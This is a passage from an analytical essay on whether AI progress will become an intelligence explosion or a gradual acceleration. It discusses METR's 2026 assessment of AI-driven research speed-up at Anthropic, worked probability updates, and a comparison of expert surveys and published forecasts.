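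Some of the 49 percent also belongs to gradual acceleration. With *r* at 1.5 and the same nine-month start, the pace of progress would triple in a little over two years, which is fast enough for a broad software explosion to follow. Judging by the spread that Tadepalli reports, only about one draw in six has both returns that high. Suppose, for illustration, that those draws become broad explosions, that the rest of the 49 percent fade into gradual acceleration, and that there is a 70 percent chance that nothing outside the model interferes. The simulation then adds about 11 points to the probability of a broad explosion and 23 to that of gradual acceleration, which favours gradual acceleration by about two to one.

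Lifland's adjusted figures come closer to a direct comparison because they cover slow takeoffs as well as fast ones. Lifland gives a 30 percent chance that takeoff lasts under a year, 30 percent that it lasts one to three years and 40 percent that it lasts longer. A takeoff of one to three years that depended on new factories would count as gradual acceleration, so the slower paths together are again more likely than the fastest. But the figures apply only after AI has automated coding, and the last adjustment came from one person's judgement.

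None of the four simulations includes rival projects that compete, copy one another or keep secrets, so their percentages can't be used as the probability of foom, in which one small project outgrows everyone else. A planner who needs separate odds for a local and a broad explosion has to use other sources, such as the historical evidence against large leads.

The 49 percent also just combines measurements that others had already published, so it isn't new evidence that could multiply someone's existing odds. Those measurements are compatible with a software explosion and with none, and they give little support for being confident of either. A better measurement of efficiency would be new evidence, and it could change the estimate substantially. Tadepalli finds no explosions among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and explosions in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

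## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

The simulations rely mostly on data from years when AI did little of the research. In 2026, the first detailed figures came out from a company where AI does a good deal of it, Anthropic. They suggest that Anthropic is now improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is the main reason. This is strong evidence against steady progress, but much weaker evidence about whether an explosion or a gradual acceleration comes next.

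### What the company figures count

Chan and colleagues collected two figures from Anthropic. The share of approved code that AI systems wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

Neither figure measures how fast the work gets done. A company whose AI writes 80 percent of its code is not five times as fast, because coding was only part of the job and people may now request code they would not have bothered to write before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

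Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure, assuming that the new lines of code were as good and as concise as the old ones. All the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 percent at their old pace, research would run 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true gain is larger if AI also helps people with their 74 percent, and smaller if some of the 26 percent is work that nobody would otherwise have done.

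Making researchers faster speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because their experiments still need chips. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress, and reports that the AI Futures Project's model requires about eight times. Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute would also give eight, since it weights labour by one third and the cube root of eight is two.

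In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's. Even if the estimate is right and progress rises as a fixed power of labour, progress would be only 2.3 times as fast if eightfold labour doubles its pace, or 2.9 times as fast under Redwood's assumption. Participants in METR's (2026) survey on AI use gave lower figures, with a median of 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work.

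### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more than polls and code counts. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and the company's records of algorithmic improvements. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

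The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A statistical model estimates from all the results how hard each test is and how able each AI system is. Systems can therefore be compared even if they took different tests, and scores can keep rising after systems have mastered the easier ones.

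METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can check.

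By the definitions in the first section, twice the old pace for three years is enough for gradual acceleration, while a broad software explosion needs three times the old pace for a year. Anthropic has therefore reached the speed for gradual acceleration but has not yet sustained it long enough, and the speed for a broad software explosion is at the edge of METR's range. The index is also only a rough measure, because a point on it does not correspond to a fixed amount of research or a fixed gain in efficiency. Twice as many points a year therefore need not mean twice as much progress in any other sense.

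According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

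Much of the answer also depends on a few models that outsiders cannot use, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Mythos, a larger type of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, and no lasting change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. The difference matters because faster growth would keep adding to progress after a one-time jump.

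Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which might give it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly. But METR found that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

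### Is AI the cause?

METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas and is confident that the change in the models was not caused by the company adding computing power faster than before. Compute was still growing when the doubling happened, however, so the finding doesn't establish what AI could do for research on a fixed stock of chips, which is the condition that defines a software explosion.

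METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, for example, AI would have raised it by 80 percent and everything else by 20 percent. Interviews and surveys fit this estimate, but METR calls it substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. AI systems could do little research at that time, so a new training method can evidently nearly double the pace of progress without a feedback loop. This also means that METR's baseline was already fast, at least for the industry as a whole.

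Still, experts had not expected a doubling. METR's researchers thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress had depended on ever more compute. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would run short within twelve months, but its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident in the result.

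METR lists reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which AI learns fastest. In the other direction, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changes real work.

### Is the loop strong enough?

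Six weeks before METR published, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) made the most detailed recent case against an explosion, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects it to progress very rapidly compared with nearly any other technology. But he argues that AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that AI has automated only short pieces of it, and that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

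METR's numbers allow a rough check of Naam's view that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. If he is right, each gain in AI leads to a further gain only a tenth to a fifth as large, and AI's help should account for 10 to 20 percent of current progress. On METR's central figures, the pace has doubled and AI accounts for about 40 percent of it, or 0.8 out of 2. This uses the guess that AI caused 80 percent of the speedup. With the same guess, AI's share is 18 percent at the low end of METR's range, where the pace has risen 1.3 times, and 53 percent at the high end, where it has tripled. The loop therefore looks stronger than Naam thought, but AI's share is still well below the 100 percent at which the loop would sustain itself.

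AI's contribution has risen quickly, but this comparison treats it as stable. The rapid spread of AI tools through a company can cause a one-time speedup even if the feedback loop is weak. The loop could also grow stronger as AI takes over more of the work. Naam's statement that there were no signs of acceleration now looks less accurate, at least for Anthropic, though he could not have seen the unreleased models and he said that better data were needed.

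The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have raised a related objection, that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. The equation for research effort already includes such a rise, which does not by itself rule out an explosion. Without crowding, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows if it takes more. It takes about 1.6 times as much if *r* is 1.5, and 2.4 times as much if *r* is 0.8. Rising costs are compatible with either outcome, especially if much of the money goes to chips.

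In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) replies to a reader who used AI every day at work and had seen nothing like the gains Patel described. Patel agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, noting that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He argues, however, that AI could become very good at AI research while staying poor at most jobs, because computers can check many of the results in AI research, as they can in mathematics. That research would then produce more general systems. Patel imagines this leading to as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would be a broad software explosion.

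Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text kept out of its training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He added that advances first tried on narrow tasks have often worked elsewhere, as when the transformer spread from translation to other text tasks and images. This is a good answer for training methods, but it is less convincing for the skill of choosing which problem to work on, which none of these tests measures directly.

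Wu also argued that better data account for much of AI's progress. Patel reported an experiment with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the gains in pretraining than better designs. Ho and Whitfill had said that such a finding might lower their estimated chance of an explosion. But the data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter them and to generate artificial examples, work that machine-learning researchers do and AI might take over. The experiment used publicly released data, and the leading companies' private data may depend more on human experts.

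Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence that the first step works better than he had believed. On the second step, a doubling of pace from extra labour contradicts economists who expected a shortage of compute to slow progress immediately. That shortage could still slow progress later, as could some methods' reliance on ever larger scale. Davidson calls the report strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

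### One update, worked through

Davidson's distinction helps explain how much an observation should change a forecast, which depends on how much more probable the observation is in one trajectory than in another. Here the observation is that a leading company's pace of progress doubles within a year, mostly because of AI and without faster growth in compute. The probabilities before the update come from the illustration in the first section, and the chances in the third column are also invented.

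| Trajectory | Before | Chance of the observation | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local explosion (foom) | 2% | 50% | 1.0% | 3% |
| Broad software explosion | 18% | 50% | 9.0% | 30% |
| Gradual acceleration | 40% | 40% | 16.0% | 53% |
| Steady progress | 30% | 10% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Stall | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 3% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 30 percent. The chance of seeing a doubling is high in an explosion because the pace of progress would normally double along the way, though perhaps in another year or at another company. The chance is almost as high in gradual acceleration, which also involves a doubling, but new hardware might cause it. In steady progress or a stall, the doubling would have to be a temporary burst or a measurement error.

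The odds of an explosion of either kind rise from 1:4 to 1:2, mostly at the expense of steady progress. A broad explosion was 0.6 times as likely as steady progress and is now three times as likely, because the observation was five times as probable under a broad explosion. The observation was only 1.25 times as probable under a broad explosion as under gradual acceleration, so the odds between those two move from 9:20 to 9:16. Gradual acceleration is still the more likely of the two and has gained more percentage points than any other trajectory.

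Foom's probability rises here only because the table makes a doubling at one of the largest developers as likely under foom as under a broad explosion. A secret breakthrough by a small team would give little reason to expect that doubling. If its chance under foom were 25 percent instead of 50, foom would end at 1.7 percent, slightly below where it began.

The possibility of error also makes the update smaller. Suppose METR would have reported a doubling one time in ten even if none had occurred. The chance of that report is then 55 percent under a broad explosion and 19 percent under steady progress, so the odds of a broad explosion over steady progress rise to about 1.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

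Counting the same evidence several times would cause a larger error. The share of AI-written code, the staff polls and the capability index all describe one company in one year, and largely reflect one cause. Someone who treated them as three independent observations, each five times as probable under a broad explosion as under steady progress, would multiply the odds of a broad explosion by 125, to 75 to 1. Someone who had already expected AI to speed up research in 2026 should also change their estimate less than the table suggests. Zvi records that several forecasters moved their dates forward after METR's report, and he thinks many of them should have done so months earlier.

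### What would separate the trajectories

METR's result does little to distinguish an explosion from gradual acceleration because both begin with a speed-up. Better evidence would come from observations that would differ between the two scenarios.

| Observation | Broad software explosion | Gradual acceleration | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress over the next two years | Passes three times the old pace and keeps climbing | Stays near twice the old pace, or climbs as companies add chips | Falls back towards the old pace |
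| Progress at a developer whose compute stops growing | Continues to speed up | Slows | Slows |
| Work that AI does with little supervision | Comes to include choosing the experiments | Expands, while people still choose the direction | Remains mostly short, checkable tasks |
| Research needed for each doubling of efficiency | Grows more slowly than the AI workforce | Grows faster than the AI workforce, and new hardware makes up the difference | Grows faster, and new hardware only just keeps up |

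The second row is the strongest test. Suppose a developer's progress passed three times the old pace while its compute stayed flat, and that this had a 40 percent chance under a broad explosion but only a 4 percent chance under gradual acceleration. The odds of a broad explosion against gradual acceleration would rise from 9:16 to more than 5:1. Developers are unlikely to stop buying chips just to run this test, but an export ban, an electricity shortage or a lack of money could create similar conditions.

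Fuller reporting by companies would help. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers, because estimates of *r* depend on that division. They also propose reporting the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms become more efficient. These reports should also cover unreleased models. According to Infobae, Anthropic estimated its own acceleration at 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

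Compute prices offer evidence that does not come from the AI companies. If software improves much faster than factories can supply chips, each chip does more valuable work and its rental price should rise. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought compute prices might already be rising for this reason. But the evidence is ambiguous, because prices also rise when more customers want to use AI, as they would in a gradual acceleration.

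These measures would give little warning of foom, because a small secret project would not appear in them. For the large developers, the most direct evidence on whether to expect an explosion or gradual acceleration is how close they are to running short of compute, data or ideas. METR studied this at Anthropic, but the company redacted the analysis.

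## What odds do experts give, and can their numbers be compared?

METR's findings fit an explosion almost as well as gradual acceleration, so estimating the odds of each still depends partly on judgement. Researchers have collected such judgements through surveys, panels and interviews, and several well-known forecasters have published their own. The main estimates range from 8 to 80 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions, deadlines and assumptions, but some disagreement remains even when the questions are similar.

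### What AI researchers thought in 2023

The largest survey to ask directly about an intelligence explosion is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), now three years old. AI Impacts emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and received 2,778 replies, 15 percent of those it reached. Each participant saw only one of three questions about an explosion, and each question received just under 300 answers.

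One version presented the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Of those who saw it, 29 percent thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 47 percent thought it was unlikely to be, and 24 percent put the chances at about even.

The other two versions asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the median chances were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

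These pairs allow a comparison of sudden and gradual change. Subtracting the two-year figure from the thirty-year one leaves 60 percentage points for a tenfold speed-up that takes between two and thirty years, so respondents considered the slower route about three times as likely as the faster one. For vastly superhuman AI, the ratio is five to one. These ratios are rough because the median respondent may differ from one answer to the next. The years are also counted from when machines can do every task, including plumbing. Machines could probably do AI research well before then, so an explosion in AI research might already be over.

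The date of that starting point depends heavily on wording. The 2023 respondents gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but the date was 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation, which means nearly the same thing. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart, and the researchers could not fully explain the gap. They analysed 1,580 responses and thought staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

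### Eight experts and ten superforecasters

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a narrower question. They recruited eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

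The participants estimated the chance that, at some point before 2029, *effective compute* would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute combines hardware and software, so a model trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, counts as a fourfold gain. The median expert gave such a threefold speed-up a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent.

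METR asked how the answers would change under various conditions. If AI systems outdid human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median forecasts were 20.5 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters. Assuming success on day-long tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

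The experts' move from 20 to 20.5 percent is puzzling. A single forecaster who moved so little would have to be nearly certain that AI would soon handle month-long projects or believe that this hardly mattered. The small change may imply neither in a group of eight, because a different person can supply the median each time. METR warns that some of its averages are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

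The event they forecast, a threefold speed-up, could also be part of gradual acceleration, because effective compute includes new chips. However, both groups thought a large speed-up in hardware was unlikely and expected faster gains to come mainly from improvements made after a model's main training run. Epoch AI's index has risen faster since April 2024, so the forecast threshold of three times the 2018 to 2023 pace may be lower than three times the 2025 pace.

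### What LEAP's 23 percent means

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of several hundred computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, together with superforecasters and members of the public. In the first round, in summer 2025, panelists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI finishes years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and develops cancer cures by itself. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance and the "slow" one 28 percent.

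A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that even the survey's slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, settle most customer complaints and produce songs as good as a major label's, and household robots can load a dishwasher. The critic considered this AGI or nearly AGI, and feared that placing it at the bottom of the scale would raise everyone's expectations.

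One of the survey's designers replied that panelists had to choose the scenario that *best* matched their views, so a future with hardly any progress would count as slow. Some people had told the institute that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The critic's complaint has since weakened, at least for research. In the slow scenario, people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. The worry about anchoring is still reasonable, because nobody tested the question with a different set of scenarios.

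The critic's other, more damaging objection was that LEAP had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which is a forecast of a vote and not the scenario's probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote might give that candidate a 90 percent chance of winning. A panelist who felt sure that exactly 23 percent of colleagues would choose "rapid" would answer 23. So would a panelist who saw a 23 percent chance that everyone would choose it and a 77 percent chance that no one would.

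If each answer is the average share of panelists that a person expects to choose "rapid", then 23 percent is compatible with no chance that most panelists will choose it. The chance could also be nearly 46 percent, if the only possible outcomes are that just over half of them choose it or that none do. In December 2025, after the critic and a blogger called titotal had pressed the point, the institute corrected its report to describe the figure as a share of panelists.

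The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030 but not how suddenly it got there, so even an accurate probability for the rapid scenario would not be the odds of an intelligence explosion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked panelists in April and May 2026 for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. This is a better question because the event either happens or doesn't, so the answer is a probability. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent. If it does happen, the median expert's middle date was 2050, with a one in four chance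 by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a middle date of 2047.

Of the experts on the panel who answered in both years, 53 percent now think AI will most likely matter as much as electricity by 2040, up from 38 percent. On average, experts gave an 11 percent chance of an impact comparable to the rise of humans. These estimates are further evidence that the panel has moved away from expecting a stall, but they concern the size of the change, not its speed.

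### Interviews with researchers

Interviews can reveal more about why researchers disagree than surveys with fixed answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through referrals and professional contacts, so the sample does not represent the whole field.

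They described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until growth became exponential and no longer needed people. This definition sets no minimum speed, so a participant who accepted it could have been thinking of either a broad software explosion or gradual acceleration. Twenty participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Yet 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned limited compute and five mentioned data. Others thought AI might learn to carry out experiments long before it could tell a good research idea from a mediocre one.

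Researchers at the companies mostly expected small improvements to be enough to automate research, while academics more often expected large obstacles that would need new ideas. Company staff said they had watched many supposed limits disappear. Academics described a culture of scepticism where raising the subject risked making someone look like a crackpot. Both groups are partly self-selected, since people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies. The companies also need to impress investors. An expert's employer is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right.

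Field and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, and the percentages in a more recent poll are shares of respondents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026. About 26 percent thought recursively self-improving AI already existed, and another 21 percent expected it within two years. The poll's definition was a system that contributes to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with less human involvement. Someone could reasonably think today's coding systems meet that definition and still expect decades of steady progress.

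### Forecasts since METR's report

Several people changed their forecasts after METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. According to Zvi, all the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research, to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had given such fast acceleration only about a 4 percent chance.

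This was the latest of several changes by the group. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put fully automated coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date more than a year earlier. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a forecast that moves by three years after one report about one company could move as far again after the next. Zvi, who puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

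Paul Christiano has also become more alarmed. He led safety work at the US government's AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that AI will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development.

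Christiano's better-known figure is a roughly even chance that AI takes over if people build it as fast and as easily as they can. That figure is a poor guide to how sudden the takeoff would be, but his one-in-three estimate does concern speed. If the event it describes happened, world output would almost certainly not have doubled over four years beforehand, so the takeoff would probably count as fast by the test he proposed in 2018, when he expected a slow one.

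The researcher Ege Erdil gave lower odds in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026. He put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Christiano's one in three covers one year, while Erdil's figure covers about two. If Christiano's odds applied to each of the next two years, the chance over both would be about 56 percent, nearly three times Erdil's. They describe slightly different systems, but the gap is too large for wording to explain.

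Other forecasts are harder to compare. Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (2026), but this forecast has no probability attached. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028, a forecast listed in the notes to *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, 2026). But as the Cybernews poll illustrates, "recursive self-improvement" can mean something much weaker than an intelligence explosion.

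The most detailed sceptics tend not to give odds. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He says the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would predict. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model to AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find. None of the three attached a probability to these conclusions, so a list of published odds under-represents people who share their doubts.

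### The figures side by side

| Who and when | What they forecast | Assuming | Figure | Where it would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Technology advances about ten times as fast within two years | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 20% | Explosion of either kind |
| Same survey | The same speed-up, two to thirty years later | Same | About 60%, by subtraction | Mostly gradual acceleration |
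| METR pilot, August 2025 | Effective compute grows at three times its 2018–2023 pace for two years, before 2029 | Nothing | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Broad explosion or gradual acceleration |
| Same pilot | Same | AI outdoes people on month-long research projects | 20.5% (experts), 18% (superforecasters) | Broad explosion or gradual acceleration |
| LEAP, summer 2025 | Share of panelists who will call AI in 2030 "rapid" | Nothing | 23%, not a probability | Anything but a stall |
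| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Nothing | 80% | Any trajectory |
| Clark, May 2026 | Recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 | Not stated | 60% | Broad explosion or gradual acceleration |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to do all white-collar work before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% | Explosion of either kind |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year | Nothing slows development | 33% | Explosion of either kind |
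| Erdil, November 2026 | An explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Not stated | About 20% | Explosion of either kind |

None of these forecasts gives a separate probability for a sudden intelligence explosion, and few give one for gradual acceleration, so most cannot be used to compare the likelihood of the two without further assumptions.

### From a conditional figure to an unconditional one

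Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that AI will match the best human researchers by 2030, and a 30 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will follow if it does. The probability that both happen is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent.

The multiplication gives the total probability of an explosion only if an explosion requires AI that matches the best researchers. If the forecaster sees a 5 percent chance of an explosion without such AI, perhaps because many weaker systems would be enough, that adds 0.4 × 0.05, or 2 percentage points, for a total of 20 percent.

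The LEAP figures need the same adjustment. Experts gave 2050 as the median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, which they thought 80 percent likely. The chance that it arrives by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and the chance by 2039 is about 20 percent. If the probability rises evenly between the dates the panel gave, it reaches 50 percent around 2057.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown has to be multiplied by the probability of no slowdown to give an overall probability. If there is a one in four chance that governments or companies slow development enough to prevent superintelligence within the year, Christiano's 33 percent falls to about 25 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists gave many of their estimates separately for different scenarios of AI progress, so it is clear what each one assumes.

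Multiplying a group's average forecasts can give the wrong result when the forecasts are correlated. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that AI will match the best researchers and a 50 percent chance of an explosion if it does, while another gives 30 and 10 percent. The averages are 60 and 30 percent, which multiply to 18 percent. But the forecasters' own overall chances of an explosion are 45 and 3 percent, which average 24 percent. People who expect advanced AI soon often expect a fast takeoff too, so multiplying published medians probably understates the group's average forecast of an explosion.

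### Whose numbers deserve more weight?

An obvious way to weight forecasts is by the forecasters' track records. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader would have forecast well by expecting whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

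Todd was more optimistic than most but also underestimated the speed of progress. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. *AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts. Events moved at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in its scenario, though it underestimated the leading company's revenue.

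In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best AI would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The test has only 15 problems, so that meant solving five, but experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

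The record is a good reason to distrust low forecasts of AI's abilities over the next year or two, but it is much weaker evidence about an explosion. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because of uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Most of the other forecasts missed in the same direction over the same 18 months, so they are more like one large surprise than dozens of independent tests. Someone who always predicts rapid change will look skilful after any rapid period. The questions were also about test scores and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, and Naam's data suggest that test scores exaggerate what AI does at work. Company leaders' forecasts were close, but these leaders have an interest in persuading investors that progress will be fast.

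Nobody has a track record of predicting intelligence explosions, and Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show who is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. They also note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

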